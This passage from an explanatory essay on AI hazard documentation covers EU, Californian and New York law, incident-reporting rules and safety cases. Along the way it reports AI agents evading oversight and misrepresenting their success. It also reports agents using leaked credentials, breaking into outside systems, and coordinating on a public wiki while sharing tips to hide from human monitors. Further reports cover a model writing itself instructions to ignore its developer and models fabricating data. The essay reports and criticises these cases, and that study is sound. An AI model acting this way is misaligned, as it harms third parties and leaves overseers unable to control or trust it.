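An independent study found higher rates than OpenAI did. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight, and about 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because they define severity differently and OpenAI graded only the last turn of each task, while Zhang looked at whole sessions. But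 a count of whole sessions is probably more useful to a customer who wants to know what will happen in a long session.

The chat forecasts, such as the 8.6 cases of harassment, are harder to judge. When OpenAI published them, it said it could not fairly check its previous set, for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation so much. Improving the method was reasonable, but a forecast is most useful when someone later compares it with the outcome. OpenAI could run the old version alongside the new one for a single release, which would take some computing time but allow a fair check.

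OpenAI's finding of no new kinds of misbehaviour in Sol applied only to conversations like those it had replayed. By September, OpenAI was testing whether agents with separate tasks would seek each other out and cooperate without permission. It began these tests after its agents did this during a cybersecurity evaluation in July and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In one test, the agent could reach a simulated message board full of bad advice, such as to disclose private information. Sol joined in on the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the advice in 52 per cent. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates are not typical of normal use. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations don't include a message board for other agents, so OpenAI could have replayed millions of them without finding this behaviour.

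## What the law asks of a hazard list

Until recently, AI developers could decide for themselves what to write about their models' hazards. Some laws now require them to document hazards, and writing a hazard down may be enough to comply. Other laws make companies pay for harm regardless of what they have written, so having listed a hazard is a poor defence.

Lawmakers changed several of the dates in 2026. In the first week of December, the position was as follows:

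| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Control of the risks of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Documents for general-purpose models, and control of the most serious risks | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, new bans in Article 5 | No AI systems that generate child abuse material, or intimate images without consent | Since 2 December 2026 |
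| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products | To products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and incident reports | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | From January 2027 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems most strictly, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses people's credit. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. Paragraph 5 of the current text, published on the European Commission's web page *Article 9*, follows the hierarchy of controls almost exactly. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and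 finally give information to the organisation that uses the system, with training where appropriate.

Suppose a provider finds that its recruitment software marks down people who took time off to raise children. A note in the manual is not enough if the provider could hide career gaps from the model. If hiding them only partly works, the provider could have a person review every low score. It would then describe any remaining problem in the manual.

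The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the whole system. Article 9 doesn't specify who judges, but it will usually be the provider, because the Act lets most providers assess their own compliance. An earlier, stricter draft would have made providers reduce risks as far as possible.

Providers also have to evaluate risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading the applications. The law is less clear on what they must do about those risks. One paragraph requires measures against the risks of intended use, and only a later one, on risks "identified and evaluated", seems to include misuse. A court would probably read the two together, but a provider could argue that it only had to evaluate the risks of misuse, not reduce them.

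The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment taking effect six days earlier postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into other products.

Even then, Article 9 will rarely apply to the developer of a general chatbot, because its duties depend on a system's intended purpose. If a business uses a chatbot to rank job applicants, Article 25 makes the business the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's developer would normally have to help the business by providing information, unless the developer has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The ban on "high-stakes automated decisions" about jobs in SpaceXSI's usage policy looks like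 such a statement, so it may relieve SpaceXSI of that duty.

The same amendment added two bans that providers cannot satisfy with documentation. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that since 2 December 2026 nobody may market or use AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. Under these bans, xAI could not defend Grok's image tool by pointing to a usage policy that prohibited such images. Nobody has tested how the bans apply to a general image tool whose filters usually work.

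### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 53 mainly requires documentation. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on training and testing for regulators, and give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A developer that knows its model invents quotations largely meets this duty by telling those businesses and keeping the documentation up to date.

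Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. These developers must test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. A developer that describes a systemic risk but does nothing about it is therefore in breach. The Commission could not enforce these rules during their first year. It began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

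Most large developers follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. The Code has a fixed list of four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

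Besides those four, the Code requires developers to list other risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must consider research, incidents and near misses involving similar models, and anything the EU's AI Office has told them. They must also analyse where each risk comes from and decide which ones are systemic. This is a reasonable response to unlisted hazards, because it makes developers look again as other companies' failures become public, but it still depends on the developer's judgement of what counts as systemic. Sycophancy in a popular chatbot could qualify as a risk to public health, but a developer that thinks of it as a problem of tone might never list it.

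Signatories to the Code send the AI Office a "model report" that explains why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must update it when they have reason to think that explanation no longer holds, for example because the model has new tools or has been involved in a serious incident. If the reason is a planned change to the model, they must update the report before releasing the changed model. They must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

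These rules came too late for GPT-4o's sycophantic update in April 2025, and they might not have made much difference. OpenAI expected only subtle changes, so it would probably have decided that the report didn't need an early update. A six-month review would have been due by then, but reviewers would have found sycophancy only if someone had thought to test for it.

The public doesn't see the full model report, and the Code requires a published summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. A programmer about to turn on full access in Codex would therefore probably learn nothing from the report.

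A listed hazard may also go uncontrolled because controlling it is nobody's job. The Code requires developers to assign responsibility for each systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into four roles: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The people in these roles must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Naming an owner for each entry is useful in any hazard list, because the company then knows whom to ask if the hazard still occurs.

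### Frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use, and a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment.

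SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework as well as publish it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken the framework quietly.

However, the developer decides what to promise. SB 53 sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company with a vague framework has less to comply with than a company with a strict one. The law also leaves out most of the harm described in the earlier cases, because deleted files, sexualised photos and a chatbot that encourages one person's delusion all fall far short of its definition of catastrophe.

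New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a duty they could not have met just by writing a document. The governor and legislature later agreed on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new state oversight office.

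### Deadlines for reporting incidents

An incident report describes what has already happened, so it can reveal a hazard that no list contained. The deadlines vary a good deal:

| Rule | Kind of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
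| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | The same, with imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must send further reports while the problem is unresolved and a final one within 60 days of resolving it.

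The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's definition mostly requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that state officials said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold. That threshold seems too high if it doesn't require a report when AI agents break into another company.

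OpenAI notified the EU authorities, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required this. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation after a report, so regulators may know only what the developer tells them.

The size thresholds also leave gaps. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models, running on local computers, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. Someone who releases such a worm would probably fall below the $500 million revenue threshold.

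### Defective products in Europe

Under the EU's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Labels and instructions count as part of the evidence. But according to the recitals, which explain how to read the binding articles, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". A manufacturer can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product", so a 300-page system card is not a defence in itself.

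The injured person doesn't have to show that the company was careless. The recitals also treat some misuse as foreseeable, including mistakes that users make because they aren't concentrating. Approving an agent's deletion request without reading it properly might well count as such a mistake.

The Directive applies to software, including software that people use over the internet, so describing ChatGPT as a service, as OpenAI has in American filings, would not take it outside the product rules in Europe. But OpenAI might argue that ChatGPT's answers are information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product when its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's bad medical advice is partly like that column and partly like faulty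 software, and courts will have to decide which comparison is better.

Under the old rules, manufacturers could often defend themselves by showing that a defect appeared after the sale. That defense no longer works if the defect came from an update or from machine learning within their control, and they keep control for as long as they can supply updates. If OpenAI released an update like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o in Europe now, it could not defend itself by showing that the model was safe before the update.

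These rules may also decide who is liable for harm caused by a fine-tuned model. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes a manufacturer too. But modifications that the original manufacturer authorises count as within its control. OpenAI sells fine-tuning and carries it out on its own computers, so an injured patient could plausibly sue OpenAI as well as the clinic that ordered the training.

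Unless other safety rules set a threshold, a change legally counts as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also makes the hazards worse or different. A developer that covers fine-tuning thoroughly in its assessment may therefore find it harder to shift responsibility to its customers. This is fair to the customers, but it gives the developer a reason to leave fine-tuning out of its assessment.

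A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What the company knew doesn't matter. A developer might have used this defence for emergent misalignment in 2024, before researchers had reported it, but not for harm that happens now. The defence would fail for sycophancy, which was a known hazard by April 2025. EU countries may restrict the defence further.

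Many of the losses in the earlier cases would not qualify for compensation under the Directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Someone could claim for family photographs that an agent deleted, but not for a business database, and probably not for files they could restore from a backup for free. Discrimination and invasion of privacy do not qualify by themselves, so a woman whom Grok undressed in a picture would need to show medically recognised harm or rely on a different law.

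The Directive did not yet apply in the first week of December 2026. Its original text covered products marketed after 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) extended it to products marketed on that day. Older products stay under the old rules, though a substantial update can bring an existing AI system under the new ones.

The EU has no equivalent law for people who want to sue an AI company for negligence, since the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

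### Warnings and design in American courts

American product liability law comes mostly from state courts, which often rely on a summary by the American Law Institute called the Restatement of Torts. The 1965 version let a seller assume that people would read a warning and follow it. The 1998 version rejects that assumption, and its commentary says that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design".

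The Texas Supreme Court applied the newer rule in 1998, in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez*. A mechanic had put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tyre exploded. Its label warned against doing this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The court still upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design was available.

In many states, the injured person has to identify a reasonable alternative design. That may be possible for GPT-5.6 Sol's deletion of home directories, because Codex reportedly now checks the target of a deletion command before running it. American courts generally don't let people use a later fix to prove that the earlier product was defective, but an expert could propose the same check. An alternative design is much harder to identify for invented facts, because no known design eliminates them. For that hazard, a clear warning may be all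 that the law requires.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* nearly tested these rules on a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with characters on Character.AI, took his own life. The chats carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims for defective design and failure to warn proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the notice was a defence. Courts may decide that question in the pending lawsuits over GPT-4o.

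### What companies tell investors

American securities law requires companies whose shares trade in the US to tell investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can face lawsuits for misleading statements. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that over 43 per cent of companies mentioned AI risk in their 2024 filings, up from 4 per cent in 2020, and that many of the entries were generic.

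In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether companies also report actual failures. They took 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports, and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the US. They searched each company's annual and quarterly reports and notices of major events for the 12 months after each incident.

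| Most specific mention they found | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the harm in just 84 of the 278 cases. For example, a company whose chatbot had defamed someone might have warned about chatbots in general. The count of specific mentions seems fairly reliable, because the researchers read all the relevant filings in full for 40 of the other incidents and found no specific mentions they had missed.

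One of the four specific mentions concerned Zillow, which reported a loss of about $304 million from closing its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm. Two concerned Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, and the fourth concerned a lawsuit against Meta. Companies mentioned none of the 57 errors by generative AI. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that these omissions don't show anyone broke the law, because a company need not report an incident too small to matter to investors.

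A larger study seems to contradict them because it counted a general warning as disclosure. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to filings, placed each incident in one of 24 risk types and checked whether the company had disclosed that type. Companies had done so for about half of the incidents. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed the relevant type of risk when Gemini told a student to die. It had not when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, and its next filing didn't mention it either.

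Companies listed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. This is roughly what one would expect from documents written for investors, because a car crash can lead to a lawsuit against Tesla, while damage to public debate usually doesn't harm any one person enough for them to sue.

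The lists are getting longer. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never mentioned fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But the lists aren't getting much more specific. In 88 per cent of the 845 incidents whose risk type a company had listed both before and after the incident, the company either left the passage on that risk unchanged or changed it without adding anything about the risk. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of all incidents.

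### A first step or a reward for vagueness

Documentation duties are practical because a regulator can require a developer to publish what it tested and found, even though it can't set a dose limit for a general-purpose model. Such rules can also use existing institutions. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI risks to securities filings and points to a 2023 rule that requires companies to report important cyberattacks within four days.

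Critics reply that a company can satisfy a duty to list hazards with a long, general list, which also reveals nothing to competitors. Cybersecurity provides some evidence for this. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' warnings about cyber risk were once associated with later breaches. The association weakened after regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include the warnings whether or not they were especially exposed.

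The critics are largely right about lists of possible risks. Developers writing for a safety regulator and companies writing for investors have similar reasons to be vague. The securities evidence is still an imperfect test, because investors and users need different information and both studies leave out private companies, which at the time included OpenAI. Article 53 and SB 53 are most useful where they require something a company can't write in general terms, such as the result of a particular test.

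Product liability partly corrects this, because a long list doesn't protect the company if the product is defective. Liability also reduces the benefit of keeping quiet, because under the new EU rules a court can order a company to hand over evidence about its product, including internal test results, and must presume the product defective if the company refuses. But liability works slowly, and only for harms that someone can prove and the law will compensate.

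Records of past failures are harder to make generic than warnings about possible ones. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many AI risks become apparent only after release, and they want a reporting system like those for medicines and transport. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, which offers some encouragement. By contrast, an AI company can currently meet most of its duties to investors by describing what might go wrong, without disclosing past failures.

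## Incident reports and safety cases: documents that say more than a list

On 4 September 2026, outside researchers revealed that AI agents run by OpenAI had spent about a month posting on an abandoned website, which OpenAI had never told the public. By the end of September, the company had published rules for reporting such incidents and early guidelines for safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough rather than just lists of its hazards.

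### The wiki incident

DSEwiki is a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there by AI agents, and about 1,000 more on other sites. The agents were doing timed tasks that involved looking things up online, and used the wiki to pass one another answers. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they also shared tips for hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

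The agents first managed to post on 24 May. A moderator noticed them in June and began deleting pages, and the agents put up backups. On 21 June, someone browsed the site from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, and the posts stopped the next day. The agents had averaged well over 500 posts a day.

The timing suggests OpenAI knew by late June, though it hasn't said when it found out. Nolan describes a Reuters story in which unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't address the claim about executives.

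OpenAI said it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to write about in publications such as system cards. It saw the wiki posts as another example of behaviour it had already documented, including in its safety notes on GPT-5.6. It had disclosed July's attack on Hugging Face within a day because it handled the attack as a security breach.

OpenAI had therefore listed the hazard and then treated the listing as a reason not to report the event, which seems backwards. A general statement that agents sometimes exceed their instructions did not help the wiki's moderator, who needed someone to stop these particular agents. The event also showed that agents in a test could write to outside websites and that a stranger apparently noticed before OpenAI did, neither of which was in the general statement.

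OpenAI also said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the EU code OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when. OpenAI is mostly right that a standard is missing, but a company doesn't need one to tell a website's owner that its agents are on the site. In September, OpenAI was still notifying some of the outsiders its models had affected.

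### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain the procedure in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. If the case is "ready for disclosure", OpenAI will report it publicly within six business days. A case that needs a "minor investigation" gets 12 business days, and one that needs a "larger investigation" takes longer.

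The slowest track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties. The wiki incident involved a third party, so it might well have gone on that track. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, which would help in such a case, but it doesn't promise to.

Constantin (2026) reports in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all six reports concern unreleased research models or training runs. In one, a model in the Astra family added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it writes for itself during long tasks, including some to ignore its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol tried during training to hide its mistakes and invent missing data. A different model, looking for earnings figures, searched for other people's leaked login keys and used one. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made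 them up.

Two of the reports describe models that put files on public file-sharing sites, in one case despite instructions to use only local files. The remaining report describes an incident like the wiki one, except that the models left their messages in one of OpenAI's internal systems.

OpenAI says it had observed all six behaviours in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to the previous October. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice at least one of them.

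These reports are more informative than a typical entry in a system card, because each describes something a particular model did. But they are much less useful for estimating risk. A count of 27 altered summaries is hard to interpret without knowing how many summaries the model wrote. Misbehaviour in training is also a poor guide to how often a released model will misbehave, because further training may remove it.

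Incidents that happen before a model's release can still matter to customers. Sol had been on sale for more than two months when OpenAI reported that the model had hidden mistakes during training, and someone who relied on it for research would have wanted to know sooner. An unreleased model can also cause trouble for people who have never used it, as it did for the wiki's moderator. System cards are published at release, which is too late for harm that happens before then.

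### The objection that reporting is voluntary

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. He said voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and wants the laws extended. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, also calls the framework voluntary and hopes it will inform shared standards and regulation.

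Under a voluntary framework, OpenAI decides what counts as an incident, which track it belongs on, and whether to keep the framework. Staff who disagree can appeal to senior leadership, but if the Reuters account is right, senior people wanted silence about the wiki. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. According to one of them, Pat Ryan, the company refused to answer.

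The system depends on employees' willingness to speak up. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three disputed this and feared the firings would discourage open disagreement about safety, while OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns. Koch treats the case as evidence against self-policing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). An outsider can't tell who is right about the firings, but staff are less likely to flag an incident if they believe doing so could get them fired, even if they are mistaken.

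The voluntary approach has some merit. OpenAI published six incidents that American law did not require it to publish, and it says it will lean towards transparency even when an incident's importance is uncertain, a standard broader than all but a few statutes set. A reasonable compromise would be to let companies write their own reporting rules but legally require them to follow those rules, as California already does with frameworks for catastrophic risk. OpenAI could still choose generous deadlines, but it would face a penalty for missing them.

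### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic has had similar incidents, and it was slow to find some of them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server that had a basic security flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and got round restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It left out the organisations' names and some other details, partly at their request.

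One case became public in more detail. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

A more serious case took longer to uncover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and reported them on 30 July. In August, while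 gathering material to share with METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A search that large is fairly reassuring, although it relied on one Claude model to recognise misbehaviour by others.

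A reporting deadline doesn't help if nobody has noticed the incident. If Anthropic had promised to publish within six business days of finding a problem, the public would still have waited about seven months to hear about the January break-in. Airlines and hospitals can often count on a passenger or patient to complain, but when an agent misbehaves in a test, the only record may be a transcript that nobody has read. A reporting policy should therefore also cover how the company looks for incidents and how long it usually takes to find them.

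After these discoveries, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a design change, the strongest kind of control. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Chen partly agrees. He says that OpenAI lacked sufficient controls, but also that its models improved faster than it expected.

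### Claim, argument and evidence

An incident report covers one past event, while a safety case has to justify what a company is about to do. Every safety case has a claim, evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties that justification to a particular context, so a system may be safe enough for one use and not for another.

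For an insulin pump, the claim might be that it will never deliver more than 10 units in an hour. The argument might be that a sensor, separate from the main software, measures the flow and cuts power to the motor at that limit. The evidence would be tests in which engineers broke the software thousands of times and the sensor cut the power every time.

Insulin comes in different strengths, though. The most common has 100 units per millilitre, and a stronger kind has 200. If someone fills the pump with the stronger kind, the sensor allows the same volume as before, which now contains up to 20 units. The claim is then false, even though all the test results are still correct. A good safety case therefore lists the conditions it depends on, such as the strength of the insulin and the version of the software, and the claim lapses when one of them changes.

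A safety case has to show that a model's remaining risk is acceptable, so a safety case for a dangerous model should fail even if the model's system card is perfectly accurate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It doesn't extend this duty to businesses that build products on the system.

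Defining the context is the hard part of a safety case for general-purpose AI, because a claim narrow enough to support covers little of what people do with a chatbot. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure intended for both narrow tools and general models. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside matters such as privacy and fairness, and the trade-offs between them. An integrated case combines technical evidence with evidence about people and organisations. A grounded case follows the practices of older safety-critical industries, such as tying claims to a context and asking for stronger evidence where the risk is greater.

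For a coding agent, this would rule out a case based only on how rarely the model deletes things in tests. The developer would also need evidence about the permission settings and about whether tired programmers read a confirmation request before they click "yes". That is an improvement, because the July deletions depended as much on full-access mode as on the model. But the structure depends on a defined context, so it will probably work better for products such as Codex than for ChatGPT as a whole.

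### OpenAI's first safety cases

OpenAI avoided much of this problem by starting with training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

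A training run is a much better subject for a safety case than a chatbot. It happens on the company's own computers, with tools that its engineers chose, and no customer can connect it to a hospital's records. The engineers can state the conditions it runs under in a page or two and check that they still hold. The wiki incident shows that OpenAI had not been doing this well, though it was possible.

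On 18 November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test whether the containment works. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

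A safety case needs facts like these because someone can check them. The argument matters as much as the evidence, because the same figure could support one claim well and another hardly at all. Thirty-five seconds is quick enough to end a month of posting on a wiki, but far too slow to stop a deletion command, which may take less than a second. The thirty-five seconds are also counted only from when somebody gives the order.

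### Confirmation bias and other criticisms

Leveson, who developed STPA, is among the best-known critics of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. She suggests that the analysis should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

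In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for some 30 years. The manufacturer had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The work on the safety case could have revealed the danger, but instead it gave people more confidence in the aircraft.

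AI developers have at least as much reason to reach the convenient answer. A training run may cost a great deal, and a competitor may be weeks away from a similar model. In April 2025, OpenAI trusted favourable A/B tests of GPT-4o over its own testers' unease, which looks like a small case of the same bias. A plain list of hazards is less exposed to this bias because its author isn't trying to prove anything.

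One remedy is to assign someone to look for flaws in the safety case. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt an argument a "defeater". For the pump, a defeater would be "the patient uses stronger insulin", and whoever wrote the case would have to answer it or withdraw the claim. This works best when the reviewer doesn't depend on the company, which is hard to arrange. When researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set the terms. It limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and their time in its offices to a few days. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have access only "at OpenAI's discretion" and want to stay on good terms with it.

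Even limited outside review can help, and sometimes just preparing for it uncovers a problem. Anthropic found the transcripts that recorded the January break-in only because it was preparing to share files with METR.

Safety cases also take a lot of work, as the pump manufacturers complained, and a tired reviewer may find 200 pages of tidy argument more convincing than it deserves. On balance they still seem worth having, mainly because they make claims that can be refuted, unlike a warning such as "the model may sometimes exceed the user's intent".

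### Hazard-aware system cards

A less ambitious proposal is to improve the system card. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "hazard-aware system card", a record of the system's safety and security problems that the developer would keep up to date. Each safety hazard would get an identifier. Flaws found in popular software already get public numbers, which a company can use to check whether its own version has the fix.

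If the $HOME error and tests that empty a database had been numbered separately, Lemos could have seen in July 2026 whether OpenAI's fix applied to his case.

The comparison with software flaws works less well for tendencies. An engineer can reproduce the $HOME error, correct it and mark it as fixed. But with a tendency such as "takes destructive actions the user did not ask for", a new version may do it half as often or twice as often without any single code change that explains the difference. An identifier for that kind of hazard needs a measured rate beside it.

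A developer uses the hazard-aware card to tell customers what it knows today, which can include hazards that nobody has controlled yet. The safety case, by contrast, commits the developer to a judgement that the controls are good enough. A developer could combine the two by writing each important card entry as a very short safety case.

### One entry for a coding assistant

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant called Tern, which people use for about 10,000 sessions a day. A bare warning would be "Tern may delete files. Please supervise it." A fuller entry might look like this:

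| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Tern 3.1, with the system prompt of 2 November |
| Permissions | Can read, change and delete files in one project folder. No network access |
| Hazard | Tern deletes a file that the user did not ask it to delete |
| First test | 2 such deletions in 20,000 sessions (95% upper bound: about 3.1 in 10,000) |
| Controls | A confirmation step that shows the full location of each file, and a snapshot of the folder every ten minutes |
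| Retest with the controls | None in 20,000 sessions (95% upper bound: 1.5 in 10,000) |
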